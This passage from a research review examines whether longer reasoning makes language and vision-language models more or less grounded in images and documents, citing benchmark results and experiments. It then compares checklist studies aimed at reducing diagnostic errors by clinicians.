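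With 50 cases and half marks for partly correct diagnoses, one percentage point is a single half mark. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful gain or a loss of several points. It also had no condition without reasoning, so it shows only that GPT-5 gained little from reasoning longer when it was already doing some reasoning.

The researchers read GPT-5's reasoning traces to see how it went wrong. In one case, it missed a ureterocele, a swelling at the lower end of the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and reported multiple cysts in kidneys that looked normal. In another, involving an abnormal thigh bone, it briefly described features of the correct diagnosis but returned to its first idea, a hip disorder. The first error fits the explanation that the model examines the image poorly at the start, and the second fits early commitment to a diagnosis, though Datta and colleagues caution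 that traces do not establish why a model failed.

A larger study gives a better estimate of the effect of effort. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, used 720 test cases from a European collection for teaching radiology. Each has a short patient history, about eight images on average and five possible diagnoses. The researchers removed cases that several language models could all solve from the text alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was:

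- 49.6% without reasoning
- 52.9% at low effort
- 54.4% at medium effort
- 53.3% at high effort
- 54.9% at the highest setting

Unlike the smaller open models, this model was more accurate on medical images with reasoning, and its accuracy did not collapse at the longest setting. Most of the gain, 3.3 points, came from the step from no reasoning to low effort, and further effort added 2.0 points. The flat result in *Radiology's Last Exam* is compatible with this, because that study started at low effort and could not have detected a gain of 2 points.

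Yao and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in two families of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number in each name is the size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.9% | 44.2% |
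| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.7% | 52.2% |

With 720 cases, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The smallest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy fell by far too much for chance to explain, ending close to the 20% expected from guessing. The 9-billion-parameter version gained 7 points, although it is only slightly larger than the models in which Liu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues saw accuracy fall with longer traces. Size alone therefore does not determine whether reasoning helps, especially as a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters gained nothing.

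Yao and colleagues favour the explanation that extra reasoning helps only when a model already reads the images reliably. GPT-5's results give this some support, because thinking at medium effort added 4.6 points with none of the images and 8.1 points with 80% of them.

The Qwen results support it less well. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 6.0 points with no images and by 5.6 points with all of them, so the benefit seems to have come from reasoning about the history and the five diagnoses. Qwen3-VL-32B gained nothing from thinking even when there was no image to misread. Qwen3-VL may reason less well about medical problems, however well it reads images.

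Reasoning models have one advantage that could help with a misread image. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, a paper from August 2026, compares thinking models with versions trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. It reports that the thinking models recovered from their errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning. This result does not show how often they recover on questions that mainly require looking.

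A higher score also does not mean that a model makes fewer ungrounded claims, since reasoning that ends in the right answer can still contain them. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 of Yao's cases and found errors in 44. Of these, 77% involved misunderstanding the images.

### Summaries and answers based on documents

Language models also make ungrounded claims about text, for example when a summary includes something not in the original article. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting such claims, has ranked models on this since 2023. It asks each model to summarise a set of articles and uses its own detection model to judge the summaries.

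Early results suggested that reasoning made models hallucinate more. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports that the company's detector flagged hallucinations in 14.3% of summaries by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, a much higher rate than for the earlier model V3, which does not reason. Rates varied among OpenAI's reasoning models. A blog post by kcalhoon, citing Vectara's ranking, gives 6.8% for o3 but only 0.8% for o3-mini at high effort, about the same as the best model without a long reasoning stage.

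In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Vectara highlights the poor results of thinking models, but the ranking compares different products, not one model at two reasoning settings.

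Summary length could also matter, because the detector gives one score to a whole summary and a longer summary has more chances to fail. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing an unsupported claim, about 10% of five-sentence summaries and 18% of ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one. Vectara publishes average lengths but does not adjust the rates for them. Automatic detection also has faults. To address them, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which describes work at Vectara, introduces a new method in which a language model is given examples of unsupported claims that people have marked and then judges the summaries.

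Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, varied the reasoning more systematically, using news, conversations, scientific papers, novels and other material. They tested GPT-4.1 with a plain request for a summary and with eight reasoning strategies, such as planning first or revising a draft. They compared the results with those of three models that reason internally, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Several strategies made GPT-4.1's summaries more like human-written ones, but often less faithful to the source. Summaries from the models that reason internally tended to be more faithful but less like the human-written ones, and GPT-5's were the most faithful of all.

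GPT-5 thus does poorly in Vectara's test and well in this one. The tests use different articles, rival models and detectors, so neither isolates the effect of reasoning. Yuan and Zhang tested that effect more directly by varying the amount of internal reasoning in one model. With more reasoning, its summaries did not reliably improve and sometimes became less consistent with the source. They suggest that a summary mainly requires faithful compression, and that more reasoning encourages a model to elaborate.

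On other text tasks, thinking neither corrected nor worsened a mistake that was there from the start. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how four models judge written sources. Whether thinking was on or off, the models gave almost the same weight to sources with impossible statistics as to sources with valid ones, and the scores for the two kinds of source differed by at most 0.03. The weak-first-look explanation predicts this result if a model never recognises that a number is impossible.

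Thinking can lower a model's accuracy even when the evidence is a few letters long. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on tasks such as deciding whether a string reads the same backwards. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on that task with thinking on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on tasks of this kind. *SyntaxBench* attributes the drop in accuracy to variation in output format on tasks that models can already do. Format variation is also the concern with the medical prompts, and it would make an answer wrong even if the model read the evidence correctly.

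Trivia questions provide a useful contrast, because the model has no image or document to consult. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the answers of Qwen3 models to the same questions with thinking on and off. It counts separately the questions that go from wrong to right and those that go from right to wrong, and calls the latter "thinking-induced hallucination". The overall change in accuracy is

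change = r₀₁ − r₁₀

where r₀₁ is the share of questions that thinking corrects and r₁₀ the share that it spoils. If thinking corrects 80 answers in 1,000 and spoils 60, accuracy rises by only 2 points although 140 answers have changed. A small average effect in the studies of images could hide changes on that scale.

Trivia questions supply no evidence for a model to lose track of, so if it answers correctly after a short trace and wrongly after a long one, there must be another cause. The longer reasoning may have led it to reject an answer it had recalled correctly, or one of the two answers may have been a guess. Either can also happen with a question about an image, so a wrong answer after a long trace does not show that the model had stopped using the image.

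## Experiments on where a model's answer comes from

A model that answers wrongly after a long trace may have drawn the answer from the image, from its own earlier words or from its language prior, and accuracy scores cannot show which. Researchers have tried to find the source by measuring how much attention the model gives to the image as it writes, and by changing the image, the trace or the document to see whether the answer changes.

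### Attention to the image

Liu and colleagues compared attention in a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model. The reasoning model gave less weight to the image tokens, especially in its deeper layers, and more to the user's instructions. When the researchers lengthened its reasoning trace by changing its internal state, its attention to the image fell further. In one example, the model correctly reported a grey wall after a trace of normal length. With a longer trace, its attention shifted from the image towards the end of the question.

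Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found a similar gap on 300 everyday photographs. Reasoning models gave the image much less attention than Qwen2.5-VL, which does not reason before it answers. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, mapped the attention of a much larger reasoning model, QVQ-72B, as it reasoned. The model still focused on the image an eighth of the way through, but after about a fifth of the tokens the maps showed little attention to it.

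The size of the decline varies widely. In the work on satellite images, Fan and colleagues found that the final marker token's attention to the image fell about 14%, from 0.246 without reasoning to 0.212 with it. Ma and colleagues found that when the model R1-Onevision-7B wrote its answer, less than 0.04 of its attention went to the image and nearly all the rest to the trace. These figures are not comparable, because the two studies counted different tokens and Ma and colleagues left the instructions out. Some decline is also inevitable as a trace gets longer.

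*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to be careful with these measurements. Information from the image can reach the answer indirectly, through words in the trace. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence for the model's response, but it ranked only 164th among the image's 176 patches by direct contribution. It rose to 51st when the researchers followed the single strongest chain of influence through the trace, and to 2nd when they added up all the chains, which ran through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

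To add up the chains, they start with a table W of direct contributions from each token to each later one, and calculate

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

Here W² covers every route with one token in between, W³ every route with two, and so on, while γ sets the weight given to longer routes. Suppose a patch contributes 0.01 directly to the answer and 0.3 to each of five words in the trace, and each of those words contributes 0.2 to the answer. With γ at 1, the indirect contribution is 5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.30, which is 30 times the direct one.

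Yuan and colleagues tested their rankings by removing the highest-ranked tokens first and measuring how quickly the model's original response became improbable. Across six benchmarks, their method identified the tokens that mattered better than seven other methods did. Its use of indirect routes is not the only difference from those methods, so it may not explain all of the advantage.

Low attention to the image at the end of a trace therefore does not show that the model has ignored the image. But if the model misread the cap when it wrote the word "badge", the indirect route through that word passes the misreading on to the answer.

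### Removing or blurring the image

Researchers can test a model's dependence on an image more directly by removing the image. Sun and colleagues first excluded the questions that QVQ-72B could answer from the text alone, which made up 30.9% of the mathematics benchmark MathVista. For the remaining questions, they let the model write a full reasoning trace, divided it into eighths, and cut it at different points. At each cut, they deleted the image tokens and had the model continue from what it had written.

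Accuracy was 43.1% when the image was available throughout and 40.9% when the researchers removed it halfway through the trace. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

By the midpoint, the image made little further difference to the result. The model may have already written down what it needed, which would be harmless. A geometry problem, for example, becomes algebra once the lengths and angles are on the page. Or the model may have stopped using the image even where a second look would have corrected a mistake. Sun and colleagues favour this second explanation and call the effect "visual forgetting", but their result fits both. The model got more than half of these questions wrong even with the image, and removing the image cannot lower the score on a question the model would have got wrong anyway.

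Wu and colleagues instead blurred medical images from the start, in increasing amounts, and tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. As the blur increased, accuracy dropped sharply with reasoning and more gradually with direct answers. The black and missing images described earlier had the same effect.

Wu and colleagues warn against concluding that direct answers are more robust. A model that answers correctly about an image it cannot make out is probably relying on its language prior. The prompts may also have widened the gap, because asking for a word or a short phrase pushes a model to guess. A model that reasons can respond that the image is too blurred to tell, which is sensible but would count as an error in an accuracy score.

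The image hardly mattered to a reasoning model in one experiment, and mattered more with reasoning in the other. These results are compatible if a model reads the image early and then works mainly from its own text. Blurring the image makes that early reading less accurate, and the rest of the trace builds on it. Removing the image at the midpoint does little damage because the model has already read it. This account also explains why attention to the image fades so soon in QVQ-72B's traces.

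This reading is still only plausible, because the evidence for its two parts comes from different models and different kinds of question. A faint shadow on a lung is harder to put into words than the angle of a triangle, so a model might need the image for longer on a medical question than a mathematical one.

### Swapping one medical image for another

The account above assumes that the model reads the image at some point. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a test in which many answers hardly depended on the image. Members of the organisation's research community used three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These were the original and two that they trained with reinforcement learning, one on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. Each version answered questions from four medical benchmarks with the right image, an image from another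 question, and a blank image.

The researchers calculated how far accuracy fell and how often the answer changed when they swapped the image. They also counted the cases in which a model's trace described specific visual findings but its answer stayed the same whichever image it was given.

The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8%. But only 39.8% of its answers changed when the researchers swapped the image, compared with 48.2% for the original model. Depending on the version, 68–74% of responses described something the model supposedly saw. When the version trained with images gave such a description, its answer stayed the same 61% of the time when the image was wrong.

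On one benchmark of microscope slides, the version trained without images scored 56% with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. In another case, the researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal CT scan. The version trained with images pointed out the mismatch and declined to answer. The version trained without images wrote in its trace that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, but then described the liver as normal.

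A model that uses the image can still give the same answer when the image is swapped. If half the patients in a set of yes/no questions have the disease, a perfect reader who sees a random patient's scan instead of the right one will give the same answer half the time. If 80% of the patients are healthy, the figure rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The differences between the three versions' rates of unchanged answers are therefore more informative than any single rate. They suggest that training for correct answers made the model both more accurate and less dependent on the image.

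The test also casts some doubt on the idea that a model writes down what it sees and then reasons from the description. In the liver example, the trace contained a correct observation that should have changed the answer but did not. Some descriptions in a trace may result from the answer or be unrelated to it.

### Wrong answers that form early

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined when a wrong answer becomes fixed and whether the image still supports the right one. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B five sets of multiple-choice questions, let it finish its reasoning, and kept the questions it got wrong. They then calculated the probability the model would give each option if it answered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the way through each reasoning trace.

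Pan and colleagues count the model as committed to a wrong option from the first of these points where that option leads and then stays ahead until the end. In 33.8% of the errors, the model had committed by the midpoint. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, at 0.285 against 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option was ahead, at 0.285 against 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end.

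Early commitment by this definition therefore accounts for at most about a third of the errors. In the rest, the wrong option took its final lead only in the second half of the trace. A narrow lead, such as 0.285 to 0.266, is also weak commitment. And a model may settle just as early on the questions it gets right, in which case settling early would not be a sign of error.

To measure how far the image supports an option, the researchers kept the question and the trace the same and replaced the image with a blank one, a blurred one and an unrelated one. They call the difference in probability the visual lift of the option:

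V(o) = P(o; I) − average of P(o; Ĩ) over the three replacements

Here P(o; I) is the probability of option o with the real image, and P(o; Ĩ) is its probability with a replacement image. For example, if an option has a probability of 0.27 with the real image and 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 with the replacements, its lift is 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07, so the real image makes the option more likely than the text alone would.

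Across the errors, the average lift of the right option rose from 0.036 before the reasoning to 0.074 at the end, while that of the wrong option fell from 0.026 to 0.015. On average, the image therefore favoured the right option more strongly by the end of the trace, but the text favoured the wrong option by a larger margin. By a related measure, taken inside the model's later layers for each error separately, the image favoured the right option over the wrong one in 61.3% of errors. The rest are what we would expect if the model had misread the image or found nothing useful in it.

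These measurements are correlational, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Their method of repairing answers is a better test of cause and effect, because it leaves the trace exactly as it was and changes only the model's attention while it writes the final answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers as usual, and the program finds the text connected with that answer. This includes the chosen option, any mentions of it in the trace, and the last piece of reasoning.
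2. The program selects the quarter of the image patches that are most relevant to the question. It marks down patches that attract attention from the text in general.
3. The model writes the answer again. In the later two-thirds of its layers, the program moves up to 60% of the attention on the selected text to the selected patches, but never more than 0.20 of the total.

For example, if the selected text receives 0.30 of the attention, the program moves 0.18 to the image. If the text receives 0.50, the program moves 0.20, which is the cap.

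In one question, the model had to say where a plant was from the point of view of a person sitting in the picture. It wrote repeatedly in its trace that the plant was to the left of some bricks, which was true from the camera's position, and it chose an option containing "left". After the shift in attention, it gave the right answer with the trace unchanged.

Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.0). On one set of questions, where accuracy was 50.6% to begin with, Pan and colleagues also tried simpler changes:

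| Change at the final answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Answer again from the same trace | 0.4 |
| Move attention from the text to random patches | 0.4 |
| Reduce attention to the text without moving it to the image | 1.4 |
| Move attention to the whole image | 1.6 |
| Move attention to the selected patches | 3.2 |

Random patches hardly helped, so the benefit depended on which part of the image received the attention. This suggests that the text's influence at the last step causes some wrong answers, and that the image still contains what the model needs to correct them. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong. It is less clear how many errors the text causes, because most wrong answers remained, and this may be because the shift in attention was too small or because the model had misread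 the image.

### When the trace contradicts the document

Removing an image shows how much a model depends on it, but not which source the model follows when the evidence and the reasoning trace disagree. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) created such disagreements with written documents, where it is easy to change one fact without changing anything else.

One of their questions depended on the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon. The researchers took the original passage and made a second version that gave a different birthplace. Another model checked that each version led to its own answer. The model under test then wrote one trace from each version, and the researchers kept the pair only if each trace stated the answer of its own version and not the other. Finally, they combined both traces with both passages:

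| Passage shown when the model answers | Trace written from the original passage | Trace written from the edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both support the original birthplace | Passage and trace conflict |
| Edited | Passage and trace conflict | Both support the edited birthplace |

Where the two sources agree, the answers show how accurate the model is. Where they conflict, the answers show which source it follows.

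Li and colleagues had the models answer in two ways. In the first, called continuation, they rebuilt the original request with the current passage, put the stored trace in the model's own thinking, and had the model finish with a short answer. In the second, they sent a separate request with thinking turned off, containing the question, the trace and the passage, in that order. The model did no further reasoning in either case. When the passage gave Fallon's original birthplace and the trace gave the edited one, Gemma4-E4B answered with the edited birthplace under continuation and the original one in the separate request.

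The same happened on a large scale. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in 24.0% of conflicts when it continued its own thinking. It did so in 78.0% with a separate request. The table adds a variant in which the separate request gave the passage first and the trace last:

| Model | Continuation | Separate request, trace last | Separate request, passage last |
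|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% |

On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, the three models followed the passage in 10–12% of conflicts under continuation and in 41–62% with a separate request.

For two of the three models, much of the difference was due to whether the passage or the trace came last. The researchers also labelled the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning. If models favoured a conclusion because it was their own, the label should have made them follow the trace more often. Instead, they followed the passage slightly more often. The early-commitment explanation may therefore describe what happens in models without the motive it suggests in people. A conclusion's influence seems to come from its position in the text.

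Continuation also puts the model in an unusual situation, because in normal use a trace in its own thinking comes from the document it is answering about, and relying on that trace is reasonable. The experiment shows how strongly the model relies on the trace, but not how often this leads to errors when nobody has switched the document.

Language priors also had an influence. The models followed the passage less often when the outdated trace agreed with what they probably knew already. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b followed the passage in 31.7% of conflicts when the passage gave the original answer and in 16.3% when it gave the edited one. The gap was wider for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model that Li and colleagues tested only with separate requests, at 77.9% against 38.9%.

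When trace and passage agreed, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.7 points under both arrangements. The trace was equally useful in both, yet the model deferred to it far more in one of them, a difference that deleting the trace would not have revealed. A similar gap is possible with images. QVQ-72B's loss was small when Sun and colleagues removed the image midway, but we can't infer from this what the model would have done if the image had contradicted its trace.

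### The last line of the trace and the instruction to verify

For Qwen3-4B, most of the trace's benefit to the final answer came from the last line. Li and colleagues gave the model all the paragraphs for each HotpotQA question, along with different parts of its trace. It gave exactly the right answer 48.0% of the time with the full trace, 46.0% with only the last line, and 42.1% with everything except the last line. It scored 41.8% with no trace, so the earlier lines added almost nothing without the last one. The earlier lines helped Qwen3-14B more, which scored 50.2% without the last line and 43.7% with no trace.

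This is an extreme form of the lost-detail explanation, because the smaller model seems to have relied mainly on the final sentence of its own summary. That does little harm when the conclusion is right. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and question set. The models still had the correct paragraphs in their input.

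Li and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B to check each step of its reasoning against the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. With this instruction, the model followed the passage in 12.9% of conflicts, slightly less than the 14.1% without it.

The model had no room to carry out the check, which makes this result less surprising. The stored trace came after the instruction, and the model then had to give a short answer at once. In another condition, the researchers let it reason again from the current passage and presented the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong. It then followed the passage in 86.6% of conflicts, and the total text roughly doubled, from 77 to 145 tokens per answer.

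More deliberation thus helped a great deal when the model used it for re-examination. The traces that had misled the model averaged only 68 tokens, so a model can favor its own conclusion over the document even without a long trace.

Li and colleagues also tested when removing irrelevant evidence helps most. Each MuSiQue question comes with up to twenty paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer to 35.0% of questions when it had all the paragraphs throughout. Removing the irrelevant ones only for the final answer raised this to 39.5%, and removing them for both the trace and the final answer raised it to 47.0%. The model had the same evidence at the final step in the last two cases, so the extra 7.5 points came from a better trace. All six models in this comparison gained more when the irrelevant paragraphs were removed at both stages than when they were removed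 only at the final step. This supports the idea that models get most of the useful information from the evidence early, at least when the evidence is text.

Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Shi and co-authors swapped the picture after a vision-language model had reasoned about it. A new message from the user could restore the model's use of the changed picture, even with the old reasoning still in place.

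### Whether length or content produces the errors

If a model's answer follows its reasoning trace, it matters how errors get into the trace. Fang and colleagues asked two reasoning models to describe photographs, then checked the traces and final descriptions for objects that were not in the photographs. The descriptions usually mentioned an absent object when the trace did, and almost never did otherwise. Ma and colleagues likewise found a correlation above 0.96 between the rates of ungrounded claims in R1-Onevision-7B's traces and in its answers.

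Neither result proves that the trace causes the errors in the answer. A cluttered photograph might lead a model to report a nonexistent bench in both the trace and the answer, as the difficulty explanation predicts. Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they replaced the answer in the trace and changed nothing else, but their experiment used documents rather than photographs.

Fang and colleagues also tried to improve the traces through training. They first removed the least informative tenth of the words from the models' own traces, mostly filler and connecting words, and trained the models to reason in this shorter style. They then trained the models to prefer traces that a stronger model had corrected. In all five models, fewer descriptions mentioned absent objects. The largest drop was from 40.7% to 35.3%, in Orsta-R1.

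The part of the training aimed specifically at the traces helped modestly. Without it, Orsta-R1's rate was 37.3%, a difference of 2 points, or six of the 300 photographs. Training on traces with the filler cut generally led to fewer ungrounded claims than training on untrimmed ones. Cutting filler adds no information about the image, so surplus words may themselves do some harm. Cutting more than a tenth of a trace worked less well, perhaps because it removed useful words too.

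Ma and colleagues argue that the content of the trace matters more than fading attention to the image. They note that attention also fades in models that write no reasoning, so this fading cannot be what distinguishes reasoning models. They divided R1-Onevision-7B's traces into passages and labelled each normal or divergent. In divergent passages, the model moves by association away from what the image shows. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three annotators with graduate-level education checked them. Divergent passages had about five times the rate of ungrounded claims found in normal ones.

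The labels may exaggerate the contrast. If a model is shown a picture of a man on a bench and writes that he is probably waiting for a friend with an umbrella, an annotator is likely to call the passage divergent because the picture shows neither a friend nor an umbrella. The claim then counts as ungrounded for the same reason.

To avoid relying on labels, Ma and colleagues developed a score called visual entropy, E, which estimates how uncertain the image tokens leave the model about a word. The score was higher in divergent passages. When it passes a threshold, their method changes the probability p of each candidate for the next word to

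p × e^(−αE)

where α controls the strength of the change. Suppose that "umbrella" has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.9, while "bench" has a probability of 0.3 and a score of 0.2. With α at 1, the values become 0.20 and 0.25, and the model now favours the bench. In the model GRIT-3B, the method reduced the share of descriptions with absent objects from 23.8% to 16.0%. It also raised accuracy on yes/no questions about which objects were present.

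The improvement shows that word choice at these points affects the number of ungrounded claims. It is weaker evidence that divergent thinking causes these claims, because a rule that favours words supported by the image would probably reduce them in any passage.

Length and content are also hard to separate, since a longer trace has more room for digressions. Suppose a normal passage contains 0.04 ungrounded claims on average and a divergent one 0.20, in line with the fivefold difference. A trace of 20 passages, one of them divergent, would then contain 19 × 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.96 ungrounded claims on average. A trace of 10 passages, six of them divergent, would contain 4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.20 = 1.36. The shorter trace is worse, but a limit on length alone would favour it. However, if the model wrote twice as many passages in the same mixture, the expected number of ungrounded claims would double.

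## Trials of checklists, guided reflection and structured reports

Telling doctors to be careful and thorough made them slower on written cases but not more accurate. Other researchers have tried tools that specify what to do with the extra time. A checklist can name the parts of an image to inspect, guided reflection has the doctor list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and a structured report has a field for each item the radiologist must assess.

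### Three kinds of checklist

Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, proposed general checklists for better thinking, lists of diagnoses to consider, and lists of common pitfalls. A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, instead separates checklists that supply medical content from those that only prompt more deliberate thinking. For the question of contact with the evidence, it is more useful to sort them by what their items refer to:

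- Checklists of what to inspect name features of the evidence. One for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, begins with "rate" and "rhythm".
- Checklists of possible diagnoses name diseases. One for patients who are short of breath includes pneumonia.
- General reminders about bias name neither. A typical item is "what else can it be?"

Only a checklist of what to inspect shows the doctor where to look. A list of diagnoses suggests some the doctor may not have considered, and a general reminder leaves the doctor to work out both which diagnoses to consider and where to look.

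### Checking with and without the patient

In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) tested whether a checklist works when users can't return to the evidence. They had 191 internal medicine residents examine a simulator that reproduces the signs of heart and lung disease. Each resident gave a diagnosis, rated their certainty and listed the key findings, then used a checklist and answered again. A randomly chosen half could re-examine the simulator while using the checklist, and the others had to rely on memory.

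Among residents with access to the simulator, ten changed to the correct diagnosis and one changed to a wrong one. Among those without access, two changed in each direction. Overall, correct diagnoses rose from 88 (46%) to 97 (51%). With about 95 residents in each group, the net gain was roughly 9 percentage points among those who could re-examine and zero among those who could not.

This is the closest test so far of the lost-detail explanation in clinicians, and its results give the explanation some support. Residents who worked from memory could not correct their mistakes, while some of those who went back to the evidence could. Confidence rose slightly among the residents who went back to the evidence and fell slightly among those who worked from memory.

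Two features of the trial weaken this reading. If lost or distorted detail had caused the wrong diagnoses, access to the simulator should have made the residents' reported findings more accurate, but it did not. One decisive heart sound may still have changed a diagnosis without much effect on the average accuracy of all the findings. The trial also had every resident use the checklist. It therefore shows that the checklist helped only when residents had access to the simulator, but not whether re-examining the simulator without a checklist would have helped as much.

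### What a checklist changes in the reading of an ECG

A later experiment kept the evidence available in both conditions and varied the checklist. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015), Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues gave 12 difficult ECGs to 16 cardiology residents. The residents interpreted each ECG and then checked their interpretation while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. For half of the ECGs, they were asked only to check silently. For the other half, they were asked to check by identifying the rate, rhythm, axis (the direction of the heart's electrical activity), hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), ischaemia (poor blood supply) and intervals (the timing of the waves).

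An ECG shows the same heartbeats from 12 positions, called leads, so the researchers could count how many leads the residents went back to:

| Average per ECG | With the checklist | With the plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Net errors corrected | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Time spent checking | 32 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Fixations | 88 | 52 |
| Share of the 12 leads looked at | 65% | 55% |

The residents initially made about 1.5 errors per ECG, counting both missed diagnoses and extra, incorrect ones. Based on the averages, checking corrected a net total of about 26 errors over 96 ECGs with the checklist and 4 over 96 without it, so most errors remained either way.

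The extra 11 seconds could account for the difference, as Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge, because corrections may not rise in proportion to time. A resident might need the first 20 seconds to find their place again and do all the useful checking after that. If corrections did rise in proportion to time, residents given the plain instruction would have corrected 0.06 errors in 32 seconds, still far below 0.27.

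Residents made about 2.8 fixations per second with the checklist and 2.5 without it, so most of the additional fixations came from looking for longer. However, the checklist also raised the ratio of eye movements within a lead to movements between leads from 6.1 to 8.1. This suggests that residents compared the waves in a lead more closely, for example to work out the rhythm. An experiment that gave both groups the same time would show whether the checklist has an effect beyond the extra time.

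The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the study included only 16 residents from one training programme. AHRQ cites earlier experiments in which the same kind of ECG checklist reduced errors, but it also cites a later experiment by Sibbald and co-authors that compared this kind of checklist with a debiasing checklist and with no checklist. Neither checklist significantly improved performance overall.

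Some clinicians may also lack the knowledge to use a checklist's items. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists and of Extent of Clinical Experience*, primary care paediatricians looked for ECG abnormalities linked to sudden cardiac death. A brief checklist did not significantly improve their detection or their referrals to heart specialists. The paper suggests that a checklist is not enough when the reader lacks expertise, as the weak-first-look explanation would predict. A paediatrician can use the checklist to find the right interval and still not know that it is too long.

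### Lists of possible diagnoses

A list of diagnoses can supply some of the missing knowledge. Scott and Crock (2020) argue in *Diagnostic error* that practising clinicians who miss a disease usually know about it but fail to consider it. If so, seeing the disease's name on a list might be enough to make them consider it.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested a diagnosis checklist with 90 medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing freely from 30 tests such as chest X-rays, ECGs and recordings of heart sounds. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining students did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct one for only three of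 their six patients. The researchers warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

| Condition | Correct diagnosis | Time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| The same, with the correct diagnosis on the list | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| The same, with the correct diagnosis missing from the list | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

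The list helped a great deal when it included the correct diagnosis. When it did not, students took 81 seconds longer than the group with no help and were no more accurate. They scored slightly lower, which could be chance, but were more confident. Students ordered about the same number of tests in every condition, so they probably spent the extra time comparing diagnoses rather than collecting evidence.

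How useful such a list is in practice depends on how often it contains the right diagnosis. If that share is c, the expected accuracy is

0.75c + 0.43(1 − c)

This equals the unaided group's 49% when c is about 0.19, so on these figures even a mediocre list would help. But the calculation assumes that the missing diagnoses are no harder than the listed ones. In a real hospital, a list is most likely to leave out rare diseases, which doctors most need help remembering.

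Students also made errors after thinking of the right disease. Those who wrote their own lists without help included the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, so in at least 16% of cases they listed the correct diagnosis but chose another.

AHRQ describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a list of diagnoses improved medical students' accuracy on difficult cases, while checklists lowered it on easy ones. A student who already has the right diagnosis can't become more accurate by reading a list of alternatives, and may switch to a wrong one.

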